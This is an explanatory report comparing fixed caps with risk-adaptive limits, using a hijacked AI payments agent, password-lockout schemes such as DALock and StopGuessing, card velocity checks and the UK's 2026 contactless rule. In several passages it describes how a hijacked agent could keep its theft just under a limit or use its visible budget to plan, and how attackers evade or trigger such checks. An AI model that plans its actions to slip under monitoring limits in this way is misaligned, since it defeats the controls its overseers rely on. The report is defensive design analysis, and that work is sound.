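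At month end, the calendar cap rises to 60 payments an hour and lets through all 480 runaway payments. That rate is also normal at month end, so the adaptive limit has to use other signals to detect a runaway. If it wrongly tightens after the first hour of a legitimate month-end run, 95 suppliers are paid on time and 385 are paid late.

### A ceiling above the adaptive limit

The calculation so far assumes that the scorer works. If it fails and the agent attempts 3,600 payments an hour, a limiter that restricts only flagged agents lets through all 28,800 payments attempted in eight hours, worth up to $1.44 million.

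With the formula given earlier, this can't happen as long as L₀ stays at 60, because g never exceeds 1. It could happen if L₀ rose, for example because it followed the agent's recent usage or because the limiter raised it after each alarm. If the payments limiter multiplied its hourly limit by 1.5 each time it interrupted the agent, 11 interruptions would raise the limit from 60 to about 5,190.

Many designers therefore keep a ceiling, so the limit in force is:

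min(ceiling, L(t))

The table shows how many payments go through in eight hours. The adaptive limiter does not restrict an unflagged agent unless there is a ceiling, and it limits a flagged agent to 5 payments an hour.

| Limiter | Attempts 60 an hour, flagged after 1 hour | Attempts 3,600 an hour, flagged after 1 hour | Attempts 3,600 an hour, never flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed cap of 60 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
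| Adaptive limit, no ceiling | 95 | 3,635 | 28,800 |
| Adaptive limit, ceiling of 60 | 95 | 95 | 480 |

The ceiling helps even when the scorer works, because it limits the damage during the first hour. Without it, the fast runaway makes 3,600 payments before the limiter reacts.

Others favour combining fixed and risk-adaptive limits. They think a fixed cap high enough for the busiest hour leaves too much room for theft in other hours. But they also accept that risk scorers fail, so they want a loss bound that doesn't depend on one. Cheng and colleagues' hard boundary served a similar purpose in 2007, since no amount of risk credit could permit an access above it.

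Parkinson and colleagues give a detailed version for agents. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily acquire more, within a range its owner has approved. Each extra permission expires automatically and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The agent can't exceed a ceiling on dangerous combinations of permissions, however much of its budget remains. If the agent keeps needing extra permissions for legitimate work, the system prompts the owner to consider changing the starting set. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a research proposal and leave open how well it would work.

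Mohammadi's simulation provides some numbers, mostly about the fixed part of its design. The design gives all purchasing agents a shared budget for unrecoverable losses and becomes stricter as the budget runs down. It can, for example, hold back low-value spenders or refer purchases to a person. If that person approves an exception, the system records it separately and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. In the simulation, the budget kept average exposure at 0.48 times what the company could tolerate.

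Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the tolerable amount. Exposure ended at 1.03 times that amount when losses were observed immediately, but reached 2.2 times when they were observed 50 time steps late, almost as bad as the 2.4 times with only the individual limits. The buying rush lasted 50 steps, so it was already ending when the delayed breaker reacted. The budget also had a drawback, because it allowed all the routine purchases before the rush but only 14% of those during it.

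One objection to the combined design is that the ceiling still has to allow for the busiest hour. If the scorer misses an attack, the company can lose as much as it would with a fixed cap alone, and it has also paid for the scorer and its false alarms. The company might also raise the ceiling because it trusts the scorer, much as JASON wanted to use better risk accounting to allow more access. Doubling the ceiling to 120 to clear backlogs faster would raise the worst-case loss over eight hours to $48,000.

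### False alarms when attacks are rare

Critics of adaptive limits point out that almost all sessions are legitimate, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and the check catches 90% of harmful sessions but also flags 1% of legitimate ones. In a million sessions, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the check could flag only about 0.009% of legitimate sessions.

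A false alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven risk checks on AgentDojo, a standard test of whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their data, and finds false alarm rates from 37% to 90%. The paper's own method had the lowest rate and missed 4% of risky cases. At those rates, it would catch 96 of the harmful sessions in the million and flag about 367,000 legitimate ones. The test used GPT-4o, now an old model, and AgentDojo isn't a sample of ordinary office work, so rates in practice could be quite different.

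The frequency of the check also matters. If it examines each payment separately, with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, an ordinary day of 80 payments has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. A limiter that slows the agent for the rest of the day after one alarm would disrupt more than half of such days.

Supporters reply that a false alarm costs less if the limiter slows a session than if it blocks it. The numbers can support them. Let H be the harm that slowing prevents in each attack it catches, and d the cost of slowing one legitimate session. Slowing is worthwhile if:

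90 × H > 9,999 × d

In the runaway example, slowing the agent after an hour prevents up to $19,250 of losses. If every harmful session were like that, slowing would save money overall as long as each false alarm cost less than about $173, including staff time. With the false alarm rate from *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, each false alarm would have to cost less than about $5.

On an ordinary day, slowing the payments agent causes little delay. If a false alarm cuts its limit from 60 payments an hour to 5 for one hour, five payments wait, and the agent can make them soon after the limit returns to 60. Blocking the agent until someone investigates might delay the whole day's payments. At month end, slowing the agent is only slightly better than blocking it. An hour at the lower limit leaves 55 payments waiting, compared with 60 under a full block, and the agent can't catch up until the rush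 ends because it needs its full allowance for the next hour's invoices.

Slowing actions also has to reduce the harm. It works against an attack that needs many small payments, because the thief gets $250 an hour instead of $3,000. It does little against an attack that needs only one action, such as deleting a database or sending a confidential file. The limiter has to hold that kind of action until someone approves it, which brings back the problem of false alarms, this time for the reviewer. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Careful reviewers might approve that many too if nearly all the requests were legitimate, but a person who sees more than 100 false alarms for every real one may stop reading them.

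### Equal cost and the agent's response

A fair test would compare limits that cause the same amount of disruption. If an adaptive limit delays 300 legitimate payments a month, it should be compared with a fixed cap low enough to delay 300 as well. Comparing it with a cap of 60 that delays none would favor the adaptive limit. At equal disruption, the adaptive limit should stop more theft if its signals distinguish thieves from busy suppliers. If they don't, it tightens more or less at random, and the company might as well lower the fixed cap and save the cost of the scorer.

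The two sides also disagree about how agents will respond. An attacker only has to stay below a fixed cap. Under an adaptive limit, the attacker also has to look normal, which may mean stealing more slowly, but one who succeeds keeps the full allowance. Parkinson and colleagues want agents to see how much of their budget each permission uses, so that they choose less powerful tools when those will do. Agents don't reliably do this now. In a test they cite, which covered 544 scenarios, six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Seeing these amounts might lead an honest agent to use less of its budget, but a hijacked agent could use the same information to plan an attack that stays within its budget.

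## Password guessing: fixed lockouts against risk-aware ones

Websites limited password guesses long before AI agents existed, and researchers have tested fixed and risk-adaptive limits against the same simulated attacker. A guessing program works far faster than a person can type, so the login page has to slow it down without locking out people who mistype their own passwords.

### Locking an account after K wrong passwords

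The usual fixed rule locks an account after K wrong passwords, and a correct password resets the count. A smaller K gives an attacker fewer guesses but locks out more people who make honest mistakes.

Suppose a user gets 7.5% of attempts wrong and each mistake is independent. If K mistakes in a row trigger a lockout, the chance that a visit ends in one is 0.075^K. When K is 3, that is about one visit in 2,400, so someone who logs in twice a day has a 14% chance of at least one lockout in 180 days. When K is 10, the chance per visit is less than one in 100 billion. These estimates are probably too low, because people who have forgotten a password tend to get it wrong repeatedly.

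*StopGuessing* (Tian, Herley and Schechter, 2018) describes a study by Brostoff and Sasse of 386 undergraduates, whose logins failed 9.6% of the time over ten weeks. Brostoff and Sasse recommended locking an account after ten consecutive failed logins instead of three, because they expected a negligible loss of security. But if an account locks after K consecutive failures, an attacker who knows when its user logs in can make K − 1 guesses after each login, then wait for the user's correct password to reset the count. Against someone who logs in daily, this gives the attacker about 360 guesses in 180 days if K is 3, and about 1,620 if K is 10.

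Organisations have chosen very different values of K. In *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), a user asked ARIN, the North American internet registry, to stop locking accounts after five failures and move closer to the US standard's limit of 100.

The current version of that standard, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), still sets the limit at 100 consecutive failures for each password or other login method on an account. The site must then disable that method until the user registers it again. Agencies can choose a lower limit. In the standard's example of a six-digit code, 100 guesses would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

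Passwords are much easier to guess than random codes. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, estimate that trying about 100 common passwords opens around 5% of accounts. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a web edition of part of the same standard, therefore requires sites to reject common passwords. The list of rejected passwords should be long enough that an attacker is likely to reach the limit on attempts before guessing the right password.

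The NIST standard also allows three additions to the fixed limit, intended to stop attackers from locking out the real user. A site can test whether the visitor is a bot, make the visitor wait longer after each failure (from 30 seconds up to an hour), or look for unusual behaviour. Signals of unusual behaviour include internet address, location, timing of requests and browser data. The limit of 100 is therefore a maximum, and any risk-adaptive limit below it is optional.

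OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from version 4 of the web-security group's checklist, also sets the limit at 100 guesses, but per hour, so an attacker could make 2,400 a day. NIST's rule allows 100 in total unless the real user logs in and resets the count.

### DALock and the popularity of wrong guesses

A strike count treats every wrong password the same. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2022) proposes also weighting each wrong password by its popularity, the estimated share of users who chose it. An account's "hit count" is the sum of these popularities, so three wrong guesses with popularities of 3%, 1.7% and 0.8% produce a hit count of 5.5%. DALock locks the account when the hit count reaches a threshold, Ψ, or after K wrong passwords in a row, where K is usually 10. A successful login resets the strikes but not the hit count.

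In one of the paper's two examples, John Smith chose the password "J.S.UsesStr0ngpwd!" and can't remember exactly how he wrote it. He tries "JohnUseStrongPassword" and two similar versions. A three-strike rule locks him out, but DALock lets him continue because almost nobody else uses those passwords. In the other, an attacker working through a list of common passwords would probably reach the user's password, "letmein", within ten guesses, but DALock locks the account after two.

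The hit count also limits how many accounts an attacker can open. If 3% of users chose a password, guessing it on every account opens 3% of them. The attacker can use guesses with a total popularity just under Ψ, then make one last guess without worrying about the lock. If the popularity estimates are accurate:

share of accounts opened ≤ Ψ + P₁

Here P₁ is the popularity of the most common password the site allows. If Ψ is about 0.1%, one of the paper's main settings, and P₁ is 1.29%, as in leaked passwords from the Chinese programming site CSDN, the bound is about 1.39%. The simulation result for CSDN was 1.4%.

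Since Ψ never changes, DALock could be described as a fixed cap with a better unit. But the number of guesses it allows adapts to risk, with several permitted if they are obscure and only one or two if they are popular. The ten-strike limit caps the total number of guesses.

### Results of the simulations

Blocki and Zhang simulated a million users over 180 days, with passwords drawn from real datasets. The users logged in between twice a day and once a month and made mistakes on 7.5% of attempts. About two-thirds of the mistakes were typing errors, and the rest were passwords from the user's other accounts. They first measured unwanted lockouts without an attacker, then added an attacker and measured how many accounts it broke into.

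*DALock* (2020 preprint) reports that in one simulation DALock reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.05%, compared with 1% under a ten-strike rule. The unwanted lockout rate was 0.08%, compared with 4% under a three-strike rule. Each comparison uses the fixed rule that does worse on that measure. The abstract of the 2022 version gives 1% as the three-strike figure.

If the preprint is right, the first comparison is close to the previous section's test, which compares limits that burden users equally. In the simulations, the ten-strike rule locked out almost nobody, and DALock locked out fewer than one user in 1,000. DALock let the attacker into one-twentieth as many accounts as the ten-strike rule did.

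Two other results from the 2022 version compare DALock with the three-strike rule on both measures. "Bfield" is a leak of about 540,000 accounts.

| Passwords used | Limit | Accounts opened by attacker | Unwanted lockouts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CSDN, no passwords banned | Three strikes | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| CSDN, no passwords banned | DALock | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Bfield, top 1,000 banned | Three strikes | 0.536% | about 4% |
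| Bfield, top 1,000 banned | DALock | 0.08% | 0.08% |

DALock did better on both measures in both cases, but the size of its advantage depends on the simulation's assumptions. Applying the 0.075^K formula to the simulation's mix of login frequencies gives about 4% lockouts under three strikes. If users made mistakes on 5% of attempts, the same calculation would give about 1.3%. The simulated users also never forgot a password completely.

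Banning common passwords also affected lockouts. With no bans, DALock locked out 2.56% of Bfield users, probably in part because a user who enters a common password from another account can reach the threshold in one attempt.

### An attacker who knows the rule

The simulated attacker knows the rule and plans around it. It knows K, Ψ, the true popularity of every password and the system's estimates. It also knows in advance when each user will log in and how many mistakes they will make. Blocki and Zhang deliberately gave it more information than a real attacker would have.

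The attacker chooses passwords that open as many accounts as possible while keeping both the strikes and the hit count below their limits. This is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The best solution is hard to find in general, but guessing the most popular passwords that still fit within the limits came close to it. The attacker saves the most popular password for last. DALock's results therefore account for an attacker who stays just under the limit.

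The attacker can also exploit errors in the popularity estimates, because a password whose popularity the system underestimates adds too little to the hit count. When the researchers based the estimates on 5% of the Bfield accounts and banned more than ten passwords, DALock was slightly less secure than the three-strike rule. They recommend estimating popularity from a site's own passwords only if it has at least 300,000 users. Smaller sites can use a general password-strength meter, but on CSDN this reduced the share of accounts the attacker opened only from 5.8% to 4.6%.

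The tests of DALock did not include attackers who know something about a particular user, such as a password stolen from another site. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) used data breaches to guess the passwords of 32.0% of the accounts they matched to a university email address. An attacker may need only one guess for a reused password, and if few other people use that password, earlier wrong guesses of similar ones barely raise the hit count.

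### One guess on each of many accounts

Any per-account limit has to allow the first guess on each account. On a site with 10 million accounts, an attacker can try two passwords on every account, or 20 million guesses, without triggering a three-strike lockout. If 0.9% of users chose the most common password, roughly its share in the RockYou leak, trying that password on every account opens about 90,000 of them. DALock can't prevent this either, which is why its bound includes P₁. Card thieves use the same approach when they spread guesses over many merchants.

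To detect this kind of attack, a site has to combine activity from different accounts. Tian and colleagues' StopGuessing does this by scoring the internet address that the guesses come from. Microsoft's technical report on the system, *StopGuessing* (2016), notes that defenders often judged an address only by its number of failed logins. StopGuessing also considers which passwords failed, and blocks a login when:

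sum of penalties for the address > threshold for the password entered

A wrong password that attackers often guess adds a large penalty, and an apparent typing error adds a small one. Repeating the same wrong password on the same account adds nothing, so an email program with an outdated password doesn't get its owner blocked. Penalties halve every 12 hours.

The threshold is lower for commonly guessed passwords. The site only has to decide whether to block a login when the password entered is correct, since a wrong one fails anyway. It can judge the password's strength at that point, so it doesn't need to store a list of users with weak passwords. A blocked visitor gets the ordinary message for a wrong password, so an attacker can't tell that the guess was right. Blocki and Zhang object that this message would confuse honest users who entered the correct password.

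Tian and colleagues assume that attackers know how the system works. In their simulation of five million accounts, one attacker abandoned each password after 25 guesses to keep it from being recognised as common. This attacker opened less than a thousandth as many accounts as one who guessed the most popular passwords, because rare passwords open few accounts. With the top 10,000 passwords banned, the full system limited the number of opened accounts to fewer than 20 and wrongly blocked fewer than 100 users.

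An attacker can also spread guesses over more addresses. Suppose each failure adds one point to an address's score, and the score has a 12-hour half-life. With one failed guess every ten minutes, the score levels off at about 104. If the attacker uses ten times as many addresses at one-tenth the rate, the total number of guesses stays the same, but each score levels off at about 11. Blocking addresses at that score might also block many legitimate users, especially where an office or phone network shares one address.

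### Guessing attacks on real websites

Real attackers use many addresses. According to Tian and colleagues, a 2013 attack on GitHub came from over 40,000. Herley and Schechter cite a report from Wordfence, which protects WordPress sites, of more than 20 million guesses a day from over 30,000 addresses in December 2016. Akamai, which carries web traffic for other companies, classified 3.6 billion of the 8.3 billion login attempts it saw in November 2017 as password guessing. These figures are old, and current volumes could be very different.

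Many sites had weak limits or none. In 2010, researchers found that 126 of 150 sites still accepted a login after 100 failed attempts. In a 2018 study of 182 sites, 131 had no limit or one that was easy to evade. Twitter and Microsoft blocked a few hundred common passwords. Researchers also described a method used at LinkedIn to detect suspicious logins even when the password was correct. Herley and Schechter found no large provider that publicly explained its defences against guessing, so it is hard to know how often such companies use risk-adaptive limits.

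Herley and Schechter also explain why these limits are hard to set. In their example, 95% of malicious requests are failed guesses from a list of 100 common passwords, as are 0.5% of legitimate ones. A request that fails this way is almost certainly an attack if half of all traffic is malicious, but the probability falls to about 66% if only 1% is. The malicious share of traffic can change quickly as attackers come and go, so the same threshold may block far more innocent users one week than the next.

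Even with the full login records, a site can't tell for certain which failures came from attackers, so it can't directly measure recall or the false alarm rate. Herley and Schechter address this by finding the parts of the traffic with the fewest attacks and using them as the baseline for normal behaviour. This works if legitimate behaviour changes slowly and successful attacks make up a small share of all logins.

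### Locking people out on purpose

A lockout rule also gives attackers a way to disrupt a site. Under a three-strike rule, anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out with three wrong passwords. Locking every user out of a site with 10 million accounts would take 30 million requests, or about a day and a half of guessing at the rate Wordfence reported. The researchers measured lockout rates in the DALock simulations without an attacker, so those rates don't include lockouts caused this way.

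DALock can let such an attack succeed with fewer guesses. If the site bans no passwords and Ψ is 0.1%, one guess of a password that 0.9% of users chose is enough to lock an account. Banning the most common passwords makes this harder, because the remaining ones add less to the hit count, but ten wrong guesses in a row always trigger a lock.

The usual remedy is to make lockouts temporary. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a NIST security requirement, explains that most automatic lockouts end on their own because of the potential for denial of service. Shorter locks force an attacker to send more requests to keep a user out, but they also allow more guesses. If three wrong passwords lock an account for 20 minutes, an attacker needs 216 requests a day to keep the user out continuously, but can also test 216 passwords. A 24-hour lock reduces both numbers to three.

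A service can also count failures separately for each combination of user and address. It then blocks the attacker's address, and the owner can still log in from home. Blocki and Zhang point out that an attacker with many addresses gets a new allowance for each one. StopGuessing also makes it easier to log in from a browser that has logged in to the account before, which helps regular users but not someone with a new phone.

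### From passwords to AI agents

A wrong password is a clear failure that the server detects immediately. But when a hijacked payments agent pays a thief, the payment succeeds just as it would for a real supplier. Some agent actions do fail visibly, such as trying to open a file without permission, and a limiter could count those. An attack that uses only permitted actions might never produce a failure.

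Password guessers also need many attempts, because even the most common password fails on about 99% of accounts. Some attacks through an agent, however, need only one action.

The idea of weighting actions by risk is easier to transfer. The company could give its payments agent 60 points an hour and deduct one point for a payment to an established supplier and ten for a payment to a new account. Each hour, the agent could then make 60 payments to established suppliers or six to new accounts. DALock's weights come from data on how many people use each password, but the company probably has too few fraud cases to calculate reliable weights for payments.

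Other attackers may also lose less through evasion than password guessers do. A password guesser who avoids common passwords gives up most of the accounts they could have opened, but the dishonest supplier from the earlier example would use only one point per false invoice and lose nothing by looking normal.

StopGuessing's address scores wouldn't help with a hijacked agent, because the agent uses the same computer and credentials for the thief's payments as for its normal work. The limiter would need to trace each payment to the invoice or message that prompted it and score that source instead.

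Attackers could also trigger an agent's limiter on purpose. If suspicious payments cut the agent's limit to five payments an hour, as in the earlier example, a criminal could send fake invoices at month end and delay hundreds of real payments without stealing anything. The company could reduce this risk by holding only the payments linked to the suspicious sender, much as a login system can block one address without locking the whole account.

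## Card payments: velocity checks and the end of the UK's fixed contactless limit

Card payments show more directly than website logins how much harm gets past a limit. A bank eventually learns about most card fraud because cardholders notice payments they didn't make and ask for a refund, whereas a website can't tell for certain which failed logins came from attackers. Banks have also used fixed and risk-adaptive limits on the same cards for years, and in March 2026 the UK replaced its fixed legal limit on contactless payments with a test of risk.

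### What a velocity check counts

A velocity check counts recent uses of a card, device or account and responds if there are too many. *Payment fraud detection*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, mentions counts by card, IP address and device. A shop or its payment processor can also count all payment attempts at that shop.

Velocity checks often target card testing. A thief who buys a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which ones still work, so they use a program to try a small purchase with each, then use or resell the cards that are accepted. Each purchase looks harmless on its own, and the pattern is visible only when the purchases are counted together.

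Which count rises depends on how the thief spreads the attempts. The table shows the highest count of each kind in an hour.

| Activity | Per card | Per device | Per shop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 stolen cards, one laptop, one shop | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 stolen cards, 500 devices, one shop | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 500 stolen cards, 500 devices, 500 shops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 guesses at one card's details, 1,000 devices, 100 shops | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
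| 500 fans buying concert tickets | 1 | 1 | 500 |

A limit of five attempts an hour per device stops the first attack but misses the second. A limit per shop would catch the second, but the ticket sale would also trigger it because it produces the same counts. The shop could tell the attack from the sale by counting declined payments, since many stolen cards no longer work. In the third attack no count rises above one, so the defender needs another way to link the cards, such as finding that they all came from the same data breach.

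### From counts to risk scores

A velocity check with a set threshold is a fixed cap. Stripe calls these checks brittle because a rule tuned to one attack might miss the next. Newer systems feed the counts into a statistical model, which combines them with hundreds of other features to produce a risk score. Some models learn from past payments that people have labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Others detect anomalies without labels, which helps to catch new kinds of fraud.

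A model can treat the same number of purchases differently depending on the circumstances. Five purchases in an hour might add little to the risk score of someone shopping on a Saturday, but a lot if the card has been idle for a year and the purchases are all gift cards. Stripe's customers can use such scores to block payments above a chosen score and to require 3D Secure, an extra identity check by the buyer's bank, for payments in a middle range.

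False alarms outnumber correct ones here too. Stripe gives an example in which 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and the system wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. Even if it catches all the fraud, it blocks about ten legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Stripe adds that customers whose cards are declined often don't try again. A step-up check loses fewer legitimate payments than a decline, because most real cardholders can pass it.

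The labels also arrive late. A customer may dispute a payment weeks after making it, so the model can lag behind a new attack. A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so it is hard to know how many blocks were mistakes. Stripe recommends trying a new threshold on a sample of payments before applying it to all of them.

### Guesses spread over many websites

A velocity check can only count the attempts that its operator can see. Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017), at Newcastle University, showed this in *Does the Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* by examining the payment pages of about 400 popular shopping sites. The sites asked for different combinations of card details, and many allowed 10 or 20 wrong attempts.

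Suppose an attacker has a card number but not its expiry date or three-digit security code. A card valid for up to five years has 60 possible expiry months, and there are 1,000 possible codes. If every site required both, the attacker might need 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 guesses. But some sites required only the number and expiry date, so an attacker could find the date first and then the code, in at most 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 guesses. Those guesses could be spread over 106 sites, with no more than ten at each.

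In the researchers' tests, Mastercard's network detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even when spread over many sites, but Visa's didn't detect it. Visa replied that the study ignored other layers of fraud prevention. The tests also predate the EU and UK requirement for stronger checks on online payments, so the results may not apply to either network today.

The difference between the networks still shows why it matters who counts the guesses. When each site keeps its own count, an attacker gets a new allowance at every site, as the payments agent did with every new session. A count kept by the network across all sites prevents this. Requiring the same card details at every site would also have helped, because at ten guesses per site the attacker would then have needed up to 6,000 sites.

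Even a network-wide limit on each card doesn't restrict how many cards a thief uses. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, includes figures for fraud with stolen card details online, by phone or by post. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, but cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Total losses fell only slightly, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million.

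UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and other authentication with reducing the average loss, and says criminals are targeting many more people to steal the same total. Criminals may be keeping each theft small to avoid checks, much as people split cash deposits to stay under a reporting threshold. But the average would also fall if banks stopped thieves sooner. Card spending grew over the same period, and fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent, so the defences did not fail overall.

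### The UK's contactless limits before March 2026

A contactless card lets its holder pay by tapping it on a terminal without entering a PIN. UK law normally requires "strong customer authentication", which means checking two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Contactless payments were exempt within limits, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, set out in the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025):

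- no single tap could exceed £100
- after the last authentication, the card could make contactless payments of up to £300 in total, or five taps in a row, before the customer had to authenticate again

Each bank chose between the £300 limit and the five-tap limit. A thief who took a card just after its owner had entered the PIN could spend at most £300 under the first, or 5 × £100 = £500 under the second. Neither limit reset with time, so, like the throttle on EU trading systems, both capped the loss however long the theft went unnoticed. The owner of a stolen card can't reset the count the way a password user does by logging in, because the thief has the card. These caps did not cover fares at ticket gates, which have a separate exemption.

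The £100 limit caused little inconvenience because most cardholders, unlike the payments agent at month end, stayed well below it. According to the FCA's *Quarterly Consultation* (2025), 82% of contactless payments were below £25 and more than 90% were below £50.

The background limits interrupted people more often. UK Finance puts the average contactless payment at just under £18, so £300 covers about 16 average taps. Someone who taps twice a day without making a PIN payment would reach the £300 limit in about eight days, or the five-tap limit in three. This may explain why the industry wanted to keep a common single limit but, UK Finance reported, broadly supported replacing the background limits with risk-based controls.

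Under the old system, banks could already ask for a PIN below the limits if a payment looked suspicious. The system was therefore an adaptive limit under a ceiling set by law. Banks could keep the count on the card's chip or in their own computers, which can also compare a tap with the places where the owner usually shops.

### The new rule

The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) removed the UK's fixed contactless limit on 19 March 2026. A bank may now skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as "posing a low level of risk", provided it also monitors transactions for fraud. The guidance in the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) suggests considering the customer's normal spending and location.

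Banks can also keep fixed limits. The guidance describes them as a clear and effective way to identify payments that may qualify, and notes that customers understand them easily. A bank that keeps the £100 and £300 limits can therefore use them to help meet the new risk test. The FCA allows banks to rely more on risk scores but doesn't require it.

In March 2025 the regulator suggested a stricter version, which would have let firms set their own limits only if they kept fraud below a reference rate, as under an existing rule for online payments. Several respondents wanted no reference rate, or only a "soft" one, so that smaller firms could use the exemption. The final rule has no reference rate, but under the guidance, a significant rise in a firm's contactless fraud could indicate that it is exempting payments that aren't low risk.

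### The regulator's reasons

The change was part of a response to the Prime Minister's request for regulators to support economic growth. The FCA also pointed out that prices had risen since it last set the limits in 2021 and that fraud detection had improved. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay had no fixed £100 limit, because the phone checks the user's identity. Several other countries leave contactless limits to the industry, such as Canada, where the limit is C$250 (about £135).

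The regulator's main argument for trusting banks was that a bank that sets its limit too high loses its own money, because it must normally refund a customer whose card a thief has used. This argument is strong for the amount stolen but weaker for the other harms of fraud, such as the time a victim spends reporting a theft and waiting for a new card, which the bank doesn't bear.

Of the 155 members of the public who answered the consultation, 84% opposed the change. Consultation respondents aren't a representative sample, but a representative survey for UK Finance also found that 76% wanted a single limit of £100 or less. Even among industry respondents to the earlier paper, 56% preferred no change because they feared more fraud. The FCA replied that most public objections assumed banks would raise or remove their limits, which it considered unlikely in the short term.

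The regulator also cited low fraud rates. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) gives about 1.3p of fraud per £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. The 1.3p rate was recorded with the limits in place, so the comparison doesn't show that they were unnecessary. The two figures also cover different crimes. Contactless fraud usually requires a thief to have the card, while about 71% of card fraud losses in 2025 came from remote purchases, which need only the card's details.

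A chart in the FCA's consultation suggests that the contactless limits were helping. Most in-person card fraud by value involved payments above £100, and phone wallets had more fraud than contactless cards. The FCA cited this pattern to explain why banks with weak controls might not want to raise their limits. But wallet fraud may be higher for other reasons, such as criminals tricking people into revealing one-time passcodes and using them to add stolen cards to wallets on their own phones.

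### The forecast of a 131% increase

Payment Expert's *Not even the sky is the (contactless) limit* (2025), a trade-press article, reported that contactless fraud could rise by 131%. The figure comes from a scenario in the FCA's September 2025 consultation in which all banks raise the single limit to £150 and the cumulative limit to £450, and banks and criminals react as they did when the limits rose in 2021. Fraud would then increase by up to £31.3 million a year over three years, which the FCA described as a 131% increase in the contactless fraud rate.

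The 131% and £31.3 million figures are hard to reconcile. UK Finance's figures imply contactless fraud of about £43 million in 2024, so an increase of £31.3 million would be 72%. For the fraud rate to rise by 131% at the same time, contactless spending would have to fall by about a quarter, although higher limits should increase it. The FCA doesn't state the base for its percentage, so the £31.3 million is the safer figure to use. A 131% increase on 1.3p per £100 would give about 3p, still half the rate for all unauthorised fraud.

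The FCA called this a worst case and considered it very unlikely, partly because many more people now use phone wallets than in 2021. It assumes limits of £150 and £450, but the new rule allows higher ones. In March 2025 the regulator had asked about a single limit of £200 with a cumulative limit of £2,000. With those limits, a thief with a stolen card could spend more than six times as much as under the £300 limit, unless the bank detected the fraud and intervened.

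The last increase offers some evidence, but it coincided with the pandemic. Before April 2020 the usual limit was £30, and it reached £100 in 2021. According to UK Finance, card fraud in UK shops, including payments with a PIN, changed as follows:

| Year | Fraud in UK shops |
|---|---:|
| 2019 | £64.3m |
| 2020 | £48.9m |
| 2021 | £48.3m |
| 2022 | £72.0m |
| 2023 | £88.7m |
| 2024 | £85.3m |
| 2025 | £86.3m |

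Losses rose by 49% between 2021 and 2022, but many shops had been closed for part of 2021. Losses were 12% higher in 2022 than in 2019, and 38% higher in 2023 than in 2019. Higher limits probably contributed, but people were also making more contactless payments, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

### What has happened since March 2026

Very little has changed for most cardholders. UK Finance still lists limits of £100 and £300 and expects most banks to keep them for now. A bank that wanted to allow larger taps would also need changes to shop terminals and to the industry rules that govern them, because many UK terminals decline contactless card payments above £100. With the legal limit removed, the largest possible tap is the lowest of the limits set by the bank, the terminal and the industry's rules.

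Most large banks also let customers set their own limits, and the new guidance encourages more banks to do so. Many people told the FCA that they wanted this control, but industry feedback suggests that fewer than 1% of customers who have the option use it, leaving almost everyone on the bank's default limit.

The first fraud figures since the change don't show whether it affected fraud. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that unauthorised fraud losses fell by 2% in the first half of 2026, to £343.5 million, while cases fell by 17%. That period includes 11 weeks under the old rule, and the totals cover online card fraud and bank-account theft as well as contactless payments. More importantly, if most banks kept their limits, little changed in practice that could have affected the figures.

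Later figures can be compared with those for 2025, when contactless fraud was £46.8 million, up 8% on 2024. Dividing that by the £311 billion spent on contactless cards gives about 1.5p per £100. This may not be a rise from the FCA's 1.3p, because the fraud total also includes fraud on mobile devices and the two calculations may cover different payments.

### The EU's link between fraud rates and limits

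EU law has a rule for online payments that adjusts the limit to each firm's record. Under Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment firm can skip strong authentication if its real-time risk analysis finds no warning signs and the payment is below a maximum amount. The maximum depends on the firm's fraud rate:

| Largest payment the firm may exempt | Highest fraud rate for online card payments | Highest fraud rate for online bank transfers |
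|---|---:|---:|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The rule is risk-adaptive in two ways. The firm uses a risk analysis to decide whether to exempt each payment, and its fraud rate determines the largest payment it can exempt. A firm with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can exempt payments of up to €250. If its rate rises to 0.08%, that limit eventually falls to €100. Above 0.13%, it loses the exemption.

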